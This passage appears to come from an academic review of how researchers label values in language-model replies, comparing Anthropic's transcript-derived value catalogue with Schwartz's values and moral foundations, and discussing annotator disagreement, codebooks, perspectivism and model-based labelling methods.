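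Huang and colleagues ran their extraction prompt on this conversation, and Claude labelled the model's responses "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". The table lists these labels beside the nearest of Schwartz's nineteen refined values and the nearest moral foundations. The matches are illustrative.

| Claude's label | Nearest Schwartz value | Nearest foundation | Problem with the match |
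|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic humility | Humility | None | Schwartz's humility is modesty about oneself, not caution about what one knows |
| Religious respect | Universalism–tolerance, or tradition | Sanctity | Tolerance fits, but tradition and sanctity imply following the religion or guarding its purity |
| Neutrality | Universalism–tolerance | Fairness | Presenting two opinions evenly is different from accepting people or treating them justly |
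| Deference to expertise | Conformity–rules | Authority | The model recommends scholars for their knowledge, while these labels concern obedience |

A strict labeller would keep only tolerance from Schwartz's list and none of the moral foundations. The profile would then omit the conversation's most noticeable feature, that the model twice declined to settle a question scholars dispute.

A lenient labeller would accept the nearest fits, which could be more misleading than leaving the label blank. Humility, tradition and conformity are all conservation values, and authority and sanctity are both binding foundations. In this conversation, the user wanted the model to uphold a religious rule and it declined. Over many such conversations, these labels would make a model that stays out of religious disputes appear attached to religion and hierarchy.

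Claude's labels are incomplete too. The model offers information so that the user can reach their own conclusion, which someone using Schwartz's list might label self-direction. None of Claude's four labels covers the user's autonomy. Anthropic's catalogue already has several entries for autonomy, so the labeller missed it, and adding more entries would not fix that.

### What the psychological catalogues lack

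Practical and epistemic values, like those in the forex conversation, make up 53.6% of the value labels in Claude's conversations, but Huang and colleagues report that few of the human frameworks they examined include epistemic or analytical values such as "logical coherence". More detailed lists can have the same gap. *D2VBench* (2026) contains 158 values, which experts compiled by drawing on Schwartz and other theorists and sorted into survival security, social order and civilisational progress. The descriptions of these three categories mention neither sound reasoning nor the quality of work.

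Some practical labels may fit Schwartz's achievement value, and some labels in the other groups may fit nothing on his list, so the 53.6% figure does not measure the share of labels that his values miss. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach* provides a more direct test, using 512 real conversations between people and language models. The researchers picked kinds of conversation that were likely to involve values, such as discussing characters or improving a business strategy. Schwartz's ten values covered 93% of the conversations.

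A catalogue can cover nearly every conversation and still miss about half the values in them, because a conversation counts as covered if a single value applies. Suppose a conversation has four value labels, each with an independent 46.4% chance of having a counterpart in Schwartz's list. The chance that at least one label has a counterpart is then 1 − 0.536⁴, or about 92%. This is close to the 93% result only by coincidence, since the two figures come from different data.

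The researchers' own list of 123 values covered all 512 conversations, but the labeller assigned an average of 47.6 values to each. That is 39% of the list, which suggests the labeller was very lenient. Leniency raises coverage more for long lists than for short ones. If a labeller wrongly marked each value 1% of the time, 71% of texts with no values would receive at least one label from a list of 123, compared with 10% from a list of ten.

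The same study compared models' scores on Schwartz's values with their scores on five factors derived from model output. One factor, rationality, covers objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence. Its strongest correlation with any Schwartz value is 0.465, with universalism, and the researchers take this as a sign that the value systems of models and humans diverge. However, the Schwartz values of power, hedonism and universalism also have no correlation as strong as 0.5 with any of the five factors, and power's strongest is −0.351. A catalogue that covers rationality but not power would be a poor choice for checking whether a model seeks control over people.

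Other gaps concern technology. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar describes a project led from the University of Helsinki to label parliamentary speeches about AI. The team found that neither Schwartz's list nor that of Milton Rokeach, an earlier psychologist of values, included privacy or trustworthiness. They compiled their own list of 67 values, but annotators agreed poorly when using it. Schwartz's theory partly covers trustworthiness, since one kind of benevolence is being a dependable and trustworthy friend. But trusting a friend to keep a promise is different from trusting a program to assess a loan application correctly.

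A more basic objection is that Schwartz's values suit people's lives better than chatbots' replies. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, argue that the values presuppose an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and that many are hard to express in a conversation. For example, one questionnaire item is about enjoying life's pleasures and being spoiled. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the theory describes broad life goals more than the specific trade-offs in moral dilemmas.

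Human lists can also contain labels that are of little use for describing a model's behaviour. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) dropped "gratitude" from a list of moral duties because it was unclear what a grateful AI assistant should do differently.

Huang and colleagues partly defend the psychological lists, writing that all of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values "seem to have an equivalent" in the transcript-derived catalogue. They describe no matching procedure, so this is an assertion, not a test result. They also give a doubtful example, matching Schwartz's stimulation with "intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "playfulness and humor". *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which adapts Schwartz's definitions for labelling advice, tells labellers not to use stimulation for learning or trying something new unless excitement or challenge is itself the goal. Most intellectual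 curiosity would not meet that condition.

Even a perfect match would show only that Anthropic's longer list contains Schwartz's shorter one, not that Schwartz's values can describe what Claude does. To test both, two people could independently match the nineteen refined values with Anthropic's 266 lowest-level groups, with "no match" as an option, and report their agreement and the number of groups left unmatched.

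### Are clarity and thoroughness values?

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a value. One objection to the transcript-derived catalogue is that "clarity" and "thoroughness" are standards of good work rather than values. An accountant can be thorough for a charity or a fraudster, so the label does not indicate what the work is for. Schwartz defines values as guiding principles in a person's life, and few people would name clarity as one. On this view, the psychological catalogues are right to omit such labels.

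Huang and colleagues' broader definition includes such labels, and they kept service values because the picture would be incomplete without them. They also connect these values to Schwartz's criterion that a value should apply across situations. To measure how stable each label was, they divided the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks by its mean. "Transparency" (1.23), "helpfulness" (1.30) and "thoroughness" (1.42) scored lowest, so they were the most stable. But even these labels vary a great deal from task to task, since a score above 1 means the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

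People seem reluctant to label behaviour that they expect from any chatbot. Arora and colleagues had a model label responses from datasets used to train chatbots, and checked the labels for 15 values. Three people reviewed each of 100 responses per value. For each response, they saw four values, including the model's label, and could choose any number of them or none. At least one person chose the model's label for 99% of the "violence" responses and 97% of the "deception" responses, but for only 54% of those labelled "curiosity" and 38% of those labelled "empathy". The researchers attribute the low figure for empathy to most language models showing it by default. The reviewers disagreed about whether any value was present in 46% of the examples, so people may also disagree about whether a response shows a value that a catalogue lacks or is just ordinary good service.

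Arora and colleagues also chose their 15 values only from the social, protective and personal groups of Anthropic's catalogue. They adopted its method of naming values but left out the two groups that most distinguish it from the psychological lists.

The case for including epistemic values is stronger than the case for including practical ones. *AI Virtue* (2026) cites the philosophical view that epistemic values are distinct from moral, aesthetic or economic values, though it notes that no complete list exists and that they are rarely pure in practice. They also conflict with other aims. Telling a novelist that the plot doesn't work puts accuracy above reassurance, and the model's caution about forex meant that the user didn't get the proof they wanted. Clarity rarely requires giving anything up. One way to separate values from standards of work would be to label a consideration only when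 the reply gives something up for it.

Huang and colleagues' stricter prompt comes close to this. It told Claude to count only values stated outright and to ignore the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. With this prompt, "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%) were among the most prominent labels. Even without the whole practical group, epistemic labels would make up about 32% (22.2 / 68.6) of the main results. Accepting the objection therefore makes the gap in the psychological catalogues smaller but does not close it.

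### Gaps in the transcript-derived catalogue

Claude answered "none" for only 1.4% of the conversations behind Anthropic's catalogue. This is weak evidence of coverage, because Claude was inventing names to fit those same conversations. A fair test would apply the finished list to new conversations, preferably ones with another company's model, and let labellers answer "value present but not on the list". The forex conversation doesn't meet this standard. Its replies came from ChatGPT, but Claude was again free to make up names.

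Gaps are likely, partly because the sample covers one family of models during a single week. Ye and colleagues note that two projects to build value systems for language models arrived at different structures, and suggest that the results may depend on the models, tasks and measuring tools. The value names are also short English phrases, which may suit some cultures' values poorly.

The sample came only from chats, and the filter for subjective judgement removed more than half of them. The catalogue may therefore miss values that show mainly in factual or routine work, or only when a model acts as an agent, using tools and carrying out tasks by itself. For example, an agent might show restraint by not using access that its task doesn't require, which seldom comes up in a chat. Ye and colleagues note that systematic methods for measuring agents' psychological traits are still largely lacking.

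The privacy rule, which discarded the rarest value names, hardly affects a general profile but could matter for safety. Anthropic's researchers found possible jailbreaks by looking at rare labels, and the rule would have hidden even rarer warning signs. The method also needs large amounts of usage data, so the catalogue cannot include a new kind of behaviour until after the model's release.

### Longer lists and lower agreement

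Filling these gaps means adding labels, which gives labellers more ways to disagree. In *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), participants assigned one of eight values to arguments that people had given to a chatbot. Average agreement in the three groups of participants was 63–68%, and rose to 81–86% after the researchers merged related values, such as comfort, relaxation and fun. Merging cannot lower raw agreement, because people who chose the same value still agree on the broader one. In the political corpus of Scharfbillig and colleagues, where the agreement score corrects for chance, merging nineteen values into ten raised agreement only slightly.

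Longer lists also have more rare labels. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) gives this as a reason why detecting Schwartz's values in single sentences is harder than work on moral foundations.

Researchers can also increase agreement but reduce coverage by narrowing the definitions of values, even if the list stays the same length. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* repeatedly revised its definitions of Schwartz's ten values until people and a model labeller reached a kappa of about 0.6. One of the resulting rules excludes advice for comfort, balance or stress reduction from hedonism unless enjoyment is the main goal. This settles many borderline cases, but advice to take a restful weekend may now have no label.

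Low coverage can make agreement between labellers look better. Suppose two labellers read 100 replies, first with a short list of values and then with a long one, and always agree on which replies no label fits.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a fitting label | 30 | 90 |
| Replies given the same label by both | 24 | 54 |
| Replies marked "none" by both | 70 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 64% |

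The short list has much higher agreement, and its labels are also more consistent on the replies it covers (80% against 60%). But the long list yields an agreed label for more than twice as many replies. If a study reported the number of replies with an agreed label beside its kappa or alpha, readers could see this trade-off.

A short catalogue can have broad coverage. The moral foundations and Anthropic's top-level groups each have five labels, but only Anthropic's cover epistemic humility. The thousands of narrower names beneath them mainly add detail. Nakashima and colleagues linked lower agreement to overlapping categories, not to broad coverage, so adding a few broad and clearly distinct labels to Schwartz's list would probably reduce agreement less than adding hundreds of near-synonyms.

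*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) took a small step in this direction by adding objectivity to Schwartz's refined values. Objectivity would be a suitable label for the neutrality in the forex conversation, but epistemic humility would probably have to be added too. The dataset's taxonomy also has two levels, so annotators can choose a precise label and analysts can report a broader one.

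## Why human annotators disagree about values in a text

Annotators disagree about values even when the list is short, though a long list gives them more ways to disagree. Some disagreement comes from overlapping labels or vague instructions, and a better codebook (the written rules for a labelling task) would reduce it. Some may also arise because people read the same words differently, and a codebook can remove that disagreement only by telling some annotators to ignore what they see in the text.

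### An experiment with 67 values

Several causes of disagreement appeared together in the Helsinki-led project that Pretnar Žagar describes. The researchers took 140 parliamentary speeches that mention AI, 20 each in Danish, English, Finnish, Slovenian, Swedish, Belgian Dutch and Belgian French. Their colleagues annotated the speeches independently, reading only the sentences about AI. They gave each text up to three of the project's 67 values, or wrote "none" or "more context". Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator, so the agreement scores cover only those 40.

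Pretnar Žagar calls the results "abysmal". The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either used. Only kappa for the Finnish speeches was above 0.2. Pretnar Žagar suggests that annotators disagreed because the list was long and contained near-synonyms, because some were more willing than others to answer "none", and because they were unsure whose values to label.

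With up to three choices from 67 values, there are 50,184 possible sets of labels, so two people choosing at random would pick the same set about 0.002% of the time. This explains why exact matches are rare. But kappa and alpha already correct for chance, and the team gave credit for partial overlaps, so the number of possible sets doesn't explain why those scores were low. A long list lowers these scores only if it makes the choice harder, for example because several labels fit a text equally well.

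Near-synonymous labels can make annotators disagree even when they notice the same thing. One may choose "compassion" and another "empathy" for the same sentence. Merging such labels helps, but when Scharfbillig and colleagues did this in their political corpus, agreement rose only slightly, so most of the disagreement there was not between the labels they merged.

### How much evidence a label needs

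One annotator in the Helsinki-led project abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven. They may have understood the speeches the same way but required different amounts of evidence before applying a label.

In *The Moralization Corpus*, five annotators with the same detailed instructions judged whether each of 150 passages from human-written German texts moralised, meaning that it used a moral value to support a demand. The two student assistants said yes for 23–24% of the passages, while the three experts said yes for 38% on average. The researchers suggest that the everyday idea of moralising is narrower than their definition, and that people apply the definition more fully as they get to know the project.

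Different thresholds for applying a label limit agreement even when annotators rank the passages the same way. Suppose a student marks 23.5% of the passages, and an expert marks all of those plus enough others to reach 38%. With no other disagreement, they agree on 85.5% of the passages, but kappa is only 0.67, about the minimum that Krippendorff suggests for tentative conclusions.

Researchers can detect differences in annotators' thresholds for labelling a value by comparing how often each annotator answers "none". Adding borderline examples to the codebook can then bring the thresholds closer together. Researchers can also replace the yes-or-no question with a scale, so that a cautious annotator can record a weak impression instead of leaving it out.

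### What 1,079 Americans saw in social media posts

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used such a scale in a much larger study. The researchers recruited 281 users of the social network X, roughly representative of the US population, who installed a browser extension that collected posts from their feeds. They removed posts that were hard to understand or unsuitable for annotators. GPT-4o then rated the remaining posts for Schwartz's nineteen values, and the researchers used these ratings to include more posts that might express rare values.

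A separate group of 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 of these posts. Each person rated 30 posts, and the typical post had six raters. They scored values from 0 to 6, rating broad groups first and then the narrower values only in groups they had seen in the post. A person who saw no conservation values in a post, for example, skipped all the values in that group. Two raters who differed in how much evidence they needed to see a group could therefore differ on several of the nineteen scores.

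Annotators first learned what the values meant from four invented posts and could not continue until they gave the right answers. They then took a test with four posts with clear answers, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than two right. The test was lenient, since someone guessing would pass 69% of the time if the questions were yes-or-no.

For each post, the researchers ranked the nineteen values by one annotator's scores and compared this order with another person's or a model's.

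| One annotator's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only (zero-shot) | 0.165 |
| One other annotator | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other annotators | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that the rank correlation understates agreement and recommend using it only for comparisons. Many scores are zero, so a small change in one score can move a value past many others in the ranking. Suppose two people each give one value a score of 1 and the other 18 a score of 0, but they pick different values. Their scores match on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly negative. If both give 0 to every value, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers leave the case out.

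Leaving out posts in which neither person saw any value hides real agreement. The slightly negative score in the other example is easier to defend, because the two people agreed only on which values were absent. They would not agree on any of the labels that go into a value profile, as with the rare label "humility" in the first section's example.

The researchers also measured how far each annotator's score was from the other annotators' average. The mean distance was 1.11 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for caring and humility (both 1.62) and dependability (1.51), and smallest for personal security (0.41). Some of this range may reflect how often each value appears, since annotators can differ little on a value that almost all of them score as 0.

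The kind of text can also affect which values annotators disagree about. *Will Annotators Disagree?* examined eight values in the ValueEval arguments, using labels from four crowd workers. Dependability had the fewest disputed labels and achievement the most. In the social media posts, however, dependability was among the most disputed values, while achievement was less disputed than average.

### Do people see their own values?

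For 8 of the 19 values, annotators who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely to see six of the values, including humility, hedonism and the protection of nature.

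This is the study's most direct evidence that people with different outlooks read the same post differently. However, none of the seven values with the largest disagreements is among the eight, so projection does not seem to explain the disputes over humility, caring and dependability.

Unclear definitions may explain some disagreements between annotators. One post points out that not every disability is visible. All its annotators saw strong concern for equality and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Epstein and colleagues consider both readings valid, because some people take the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others. But Schwartz uses "humility" to mean modesty about oneself. A codebook that defined it this way, and excluded caution about judging others, would probably settle this case.

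The personalised model is another source of evidence. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts. The researchers used these ratings to choose 25 questions, each about one value in one post, that captured the main ways people differed. Every annotator in the main study answered these questions. For each value, a statistical model then combined an annotator's answers with the fine-tuned model's prediction to estimate how that annotator would score a new post.

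People agreed with the personalised model more than with each other, but this alone does not show that they have different, stable ways of reading. If everyone's scores were a shared reading plus random error, a perfect prediction of that reading would correlate with one person's scores at about √0.201, or 0.45. A model can therefore agree with someone more than a randomly chosen person does, without using any information about that individual, because its predictions do not include another person's random errors.

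Fine-tuning GPT-4o raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294, and adjusting the fine-tuned model to the individual raised it further to 0.334. This second, much smaller gain may come partly from extra training data, since the researchers fine-tuned the model on 600 posts but trained the personalised part on people's ratings of 3,000. Individual differences probably exist, but these results suggest that a model gains more from learning how people generally read a text than from learning how individuals differ.

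### Whose value is it?

People can also agree about a text's meaning and still disagree about whose values to label. In a speech annotated for the Helsinki-led project, the British politician Kemi Badenoch says that many members of parliament enjoy driving and see driverless cars as a threat to their hobby. She hates driving and would rather spend the time on something else. Her position might express progress, efficiency or convenience, while the members she describes might care about safety or autonomy. Either position could also express independence. The annotators were unsure whether to label only the speaker's values, and whether a value still counts if the speaker rejects it.

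Labelling a chatbot's replies is harder still, because the model often writes on someone else's behalf. The table applies three possible labelling rules to three invented replies.

| What the labeller looks for | A prayer the user requested | An advert the user requested for a watch that impresses colleagues | A warning, which the user did not request, to read a contract before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
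| Values in the text itself | Devotion | Status | Caution |
| Values in how the model treats the user | Helpfulness | Helpfulness | Concern for the user |
| Values the model adds on its own initiative | None | None | Caution |

Each rule is reasonable, but if annotators are not told which one to use, some will disagree even when they understand a reply in the same way. The choice also affects the conclusions, because under the first rule a model that writes many prayers will appear religious even if it writes them only because users ask.

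When Huang and colleagues checked the value labels for Claude's conversations, they had difficulty telling whether Claude endorsed the content it wrote or was only accommodating a request. They note that writing a prayer implies some acceptance of its values, because Claude refuses to write content it strongly disagrees with. But writing the prayer shows only that the request was acceptable, and the same model may also write a prayer for another religion. The researchers found the distinction harder to draw for real-world material such as marketing than for fiction. When users asked for persuasive text, such as social media posts, the classifier often wrongly concluded that Claude strongly supported the users' values.

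Their main prompt does not settle the question because it covers both the assistant's own values and the user's values that the assistant supports. The stricter prompt covers values the assistant states outright and excludes text that is only as value-laden as the user's request requires, so it would rule out "devotion" for the prayer. But it would also miss fairness that an assistant shows by presenting several sides of a dispute without saying that balance matters. Reviewers approved 98.8% of the labels under both prompts, so their approval cannot show which prompt gives the better description.

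Labellers can also disagree about ordinary helpfulness. Developers design assistants to be helpful, professional and enthusiastic, so one labeller may mark nearly every reply as helpful while another marks only replies that show unusual effort. Huang and colleagues' reviewers had particular trouble distinguishing mild from strong support for a user's values. A codebook could use separate labels for ordinary and exceptional service, with an example of each for common tasks.

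A value in a reply may also repeat the user's. Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of cases where it supported the user's values, but in only 1.2% where it strongly resisted them. Values are therefore easier to attribute to a model when it resists, because they are unlikely to come from the user. Claude also stated its values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed a request. But mild and strong resistance together made up only 5.4% of the conversations, and strong resistance typically involved requests for harmful or unethical content. A profile based on these cases would be easier to attribute to the model but would cover little of its everyday advice.

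### Keeping the disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that some disagreement between annotators is information rather than error. Perspectivist researchers keep each person's labels instead of replacing them with a majority vote, and they often train models to predict how individuals will label a text. Researchers in language processing now generally accept disagreement as a basic feature of subjective tasks, according to *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025).

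People often disagreed about whether a text in the moral foundations corpora had any moral content. Skorski and Landowska say that the method they used on these corpora captures inherent human disagreement, but it still assumes that each foundation is either present in a text or absent from it. A perspectivist might instead say that when some readers think a post expresses loyalty and others do not, both groups are right.

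Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that the right way to annotate depends on what the dataset is for. Descriptive annotation encourages annotators to give their own views, so it suits studies of how beliefs differ. To train a model to follow one view, researchers can use prescriptive annotation, which asks all annotators to apply that view consistently. They advise researchers to choose one approach explicitly, because a dataset that mixes them serves neither purpose well. For example, a company would need prescriptive labels to check whether its chatbot follows a written policy, but descriptive labels to study how the public perceives it.

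Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, found very low agreement with descriptive instructions, which told labellers to follow their own perspectives. Five computer science students labelled 50 comments from a Dutch municipality's survey on energy policy. Their agreement on values, measured by a version of kappa for several labellers, was 0.014, almost exactly what chance would give. Their agreement on the comments' topics was 0.51, so carelessness alone does not explain the disagreement about values. But the study is small, and the students chose from 54 detailed values, which the researchers later grouped into 20.

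*Learning Moral Diversity* provides the strongest evidence for perspectivism in moral labelling. It tests whether a model can learn the habits of the 23 people who labelled the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict whether a given annotator would mark a foundation's virtue, its vice or neither.

| What the model can learn about each annotator | Average F1 score |
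|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.6 |
| How readily the annotator uses each of the three answers | 66.8 |
| How the annotator responds to different kinds of text | 72.8 |

The second version could learn, for example, that an annotator rarely applies moral labels. It performed about as well when the researchers replaced what it had learned with a count of how often each annotator used each answer. The first 4.2 points of improvement may therefore come mainly from differences in annotators' thresholds.

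The other 6.0 points depend on what a tweet says, so they could reflect different moral perspectives. The total improvement was largest for purity and authority, foundations that conservatives tend to value more than liberals do. But a model can also learn a mistake that an annotator makes consistently. Someone who thinks "authority" covers every mention of the police will be as predictable as someone with strong views about obedience. Some annotators also had no tweets in common, so the model may have learned something about the topics each person worked on.

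Modelling individuals also has a practical drawback. When the researchers averaged the third version's predictions for all 23 annotators, the result was a much worse predictor of a tweet's combined label than a standard model trained on combined labels. They attribute this partly to asking the model how annotators would label tweets on topics they had never seen. Most chatbot evaluations need a single label or score for each reply, so they could not use such a model without a better way to combine its predictions.

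Some disagreement depends more on the text than on the reader. Falk and Lapesa found that a text's complexity and polarity (how positive or negative it is) affected how much people's labels varied and how uncertain well-calibrated models were. *Will Annotators Disagree?* gives the example of a ValueEval argument that a system with many parties would bring fresh ideas. One annotator chose universalism, and another chose achievement and personal security. The researchers suggest that the first annotator was thinking of equal opportunities, while the second was thinking of solving problems and keeping citizens secure. The argument mentions none of these benefits, so each annotator had to supply a reason.

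The same study tested whether models could predict which arguments annotators would disagree about. A model trained directly to predict disagreement achieved an F1 score of 0.80, while the best method that first predicted each annotator's labels scored 0.36. The scores are not fully comparable, because the researchers could balance the data with paraphrased examples only for the direct method. Still, the direct model's score suggests that disagreement can often be predicted from an argument's wording, without information about the annotators.

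### The case for better codebooks and training

Researchers who favour codebooks and training can accept that people hold different values and still argue that a value label is a technical term, like a diagnosis, and that annotators have to learn its definition before their disagreements mean anything. If one annotator thinks humility includes caution about judging others and another does not, they are using the same label for different concepts.

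In *The Moralization Corpus*, two annotators with a background in linguistics used a checklist with positive and negative examples to decide whether passages moralised, and their kappa was 0.71. That is well above most scores for value labels, but a yes-or-no question about moralising is easier than choosing among nineteen values.

On the 150 passages that five people labelled, the experts agreed with each other more than the students did. The students used the label less often, which made them more likely to agree by chance. At the reported rates, two students would agree by chance on 64% of passages and two experts on 53%, so the experts' higher agreement cannot be a result of how often they used the label.

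Why the experts agreed is less clear. They were the project's leader and two doctoral researchers, who had worked with the definition for more than a year. They may have become better at recognising moralising, or settled on shared conventions that outsiders would not reach from the written instructions. Krippendorff's requirement that annotators work without conferring guards against the second possibility. To rule it out, the project could train new annotators who have had no contact with the team and see whether they agree as closely as the experts did.

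The Dutch survey study also suggests that annotators' training may affect how they label values. A language model predicted one student's value labels most accurately, with a best F1 score of 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the least predictable student. The most predictable student was also the most familiar with value theory. Dobrinoiu and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may have made the labels more systematic, but one person is not enough to establish that.

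*Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) gives a more general reason to treat disagreement as error. It found that removing the noisiest annotations from the training data improved the classification of moral foundations. This seems to contradict *Learning Moral Diversity*, where keeping individual differences helped, but the two results may be compatible. Removing unusual labels can help a model predict what most people would say, while keeping them can help it predict what a particular person would say.

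Perspectivists also need careful annotators. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of the field, cites an earlier review's conclusion that learning from disagreement requires large datasets with many judgements of each text by high-quality annotators. If only two people label a text and they disagree, researchers cannot tell whether the disagreement reflects a difference in perspective or a mistake.

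### Telling the explanations apart

Asking annotators to label the same texts again after a few weeks would separate stable differences between them from random inconsistency. The two readers of the Russian texts agreed on 62.4% of them. If each reader repeated about 62% of their own labels, random inconsistency could explain all their disagreement, but if they repeated 95%, most of it would be a stable difference. That difference could still come from a misunderstood definition, so researchers would need further tests.

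| Test | Expected if definitions are the problem | Expected if people read the text differently |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators explain their labels | They describe the value differently | They describe the value in the same way but the text differently |
| New annotators use a clearer codebook on new texts | Agreement rises sharply | Agreement rises little, unless the codebook prescribes one reading |
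| Researchers compare the remaining disagreements with annotators' own values | There is no consistent link | Annotators with similar values tend to choose similar labels |

Annotators may agree with each other more under a new codebook but still interpret the text differently, because they may follow a rule that doesn't match their own reading. Researchers could check this by asking annotators both which label the codebook requires for each text and which values they personally see in it. If annotators agree on the label but differ on the values they see, the codebook works and they really do read the text differently.

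The most informative finding would be that disagreements are still linked to annotators' own values after the annotators have shown that they understand the definitions and use similar thresholds. Epstein and colleagues' result for eight values comes closest, but their test let people continue with only two of four answers right. A stricter test could require annotators to apply all nineteen definitions correctly to clear examples before they rate real posts.

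Researchers could begin by using existing data to check whether annotators who respond to tweets in similar ways also share moral or political views, after allowing for how often each person uses each label. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus project recorded annotators' political views and their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, but *Learning Moral Diversity* did not have access to this information.

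## Language models as the labellers

Researchers can ask people to label a few hundred replies twice, weeks apart, but this is impractical for the 308,210 conversations in Anthropic's main sample. Almost all large studies of model values therefore use a language model as the labeller. The labels depend on which model the researchers choose and how they prompt it.

### Five ways to ask for a label

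The table applies the main procedures to the career advice from the first section, in which a chatbot suggested redesigning a job or learning something new. The free names come from Huang and colleagues, and the other answers are illustrations.

| Procedure | What the researchers ask | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free naming | Which values does the reply show? | "Personal agency", "professional growth" |
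| Yes-or-no questions | Does the reply express self-direction? Achievement? Power? | Yes; yes; no |
| Ranked choice | Which three values fit best? | Self-direction, achievement, stimulation |
| Trained classifier | Is each statement relevant to self-direction, and does it support it? | +0.85 |
| Generated rubric | Which of seven written strategies is the reply closest to? | Strategy 5 for "personal agency" |

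In free naming, which Anthropic used for its catalogue, the model writes a few short value names for each conversation, and a program then groups the names. This method can find values that nobody thought to list.

Researchers can ask a model a yes-or-no question about each item on a fixed list, so a text can receive several labels or none. Skorski and Landowska did this for moral foundations, and Wu and Piper did it for Schwartz values.

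With ranked choice, the model picks the three best-fitting values and puts them in order, as in the Russian study by Chetvergov and colleagues, so a text that expresses only one value still gets three labels.

A trained classifier is a model that researchers have adapted to the labelling task. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) made ValueLlama by training Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on existing collections of value statements. Another model first breaks a text into self-contained statements, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." For each statement and value, ValueLlama estimates the probability that the value is relevant. If that probability is above 0.5, it also estimates the probabilities that the statement supports and opposes the value. The score is the probability of support minus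 the probability of opposition, so 0.90 and 0.05 give 0.85. A value gets no score for a statement if it is irrelevant or neither supported nor opposed. The final result for each value is the average of its scores across statements.

On 200 questionnaire statements about values absent from its training data, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time. Always answering "support" would have been right 73% of the time on the second judgement, because 146 of the statements supported their value. Annotators found that the extracted statements met the researchers' criteria in over 85% of cases. If errors in extraction, relevance, and support or opposition were independent, all three steps would succeed about 70% of the time (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.915). Chatbot replies are probably harder to label, since questionnaire statements are written to express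 a value plainly.

### Scoring against a generated rubric

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that chatbots handle differently from one another. Such requests may expose gaps or contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from Anthropic's 3,307 values and had language models write a request for each pair that set the two values against each other. In the request for "task adherence" and "business optimization", for example, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote two more versions of each request, one leaning towards each value. This produced over 410,000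 usable scenarios, of which about 300,000 were distinct enough that they might draw different behaviour. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded.

Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale for each value in a pair, with seven response strategies from extreme opposition (0) through neutrality (3) to extreme favour (6). Each scale had to vary one value while holding the other steady. For the cloud request, strategy 6 for "task adherence" might be to write the paragraph exactly as asked, and strategy 0 might be to refuse. A model labeller then read all twelve responses together and matched each one to a strategy on both scales.

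Zhang and colleagues write that they avoided asking for scores directly because the results are often unreliable and inconsistent. Their rubric ties each score to a written strategy that someone else can check, so the labeller doesn't have to decide what "4 out of 6" means. But each request has its own rubric, so a 4 on one request may not be as strong as a 4 on another. A badly written rubric also affects the scores of all twelve models.

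The method therefore suits comparisons between models on the same request. To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and took the larger. They used a threshold of 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

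In the paper, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's specification. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.42, and each pair of models gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the responses. This agreement score does not apply to the value scores, because two models could agree that a response favours "task adherence" and still disagree about whether the specification allows it.

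Other researchers do ask for scores directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score social media posts from 0 to 6 on all nineteen of Schwartz's refined values in a single prompt, with definitions and two worked examples. On average, its scores were closer to the crowd's than an individual person's scores were, so direct scoring can work reasonably well, at least by that standard.

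### Picking values and ranking them

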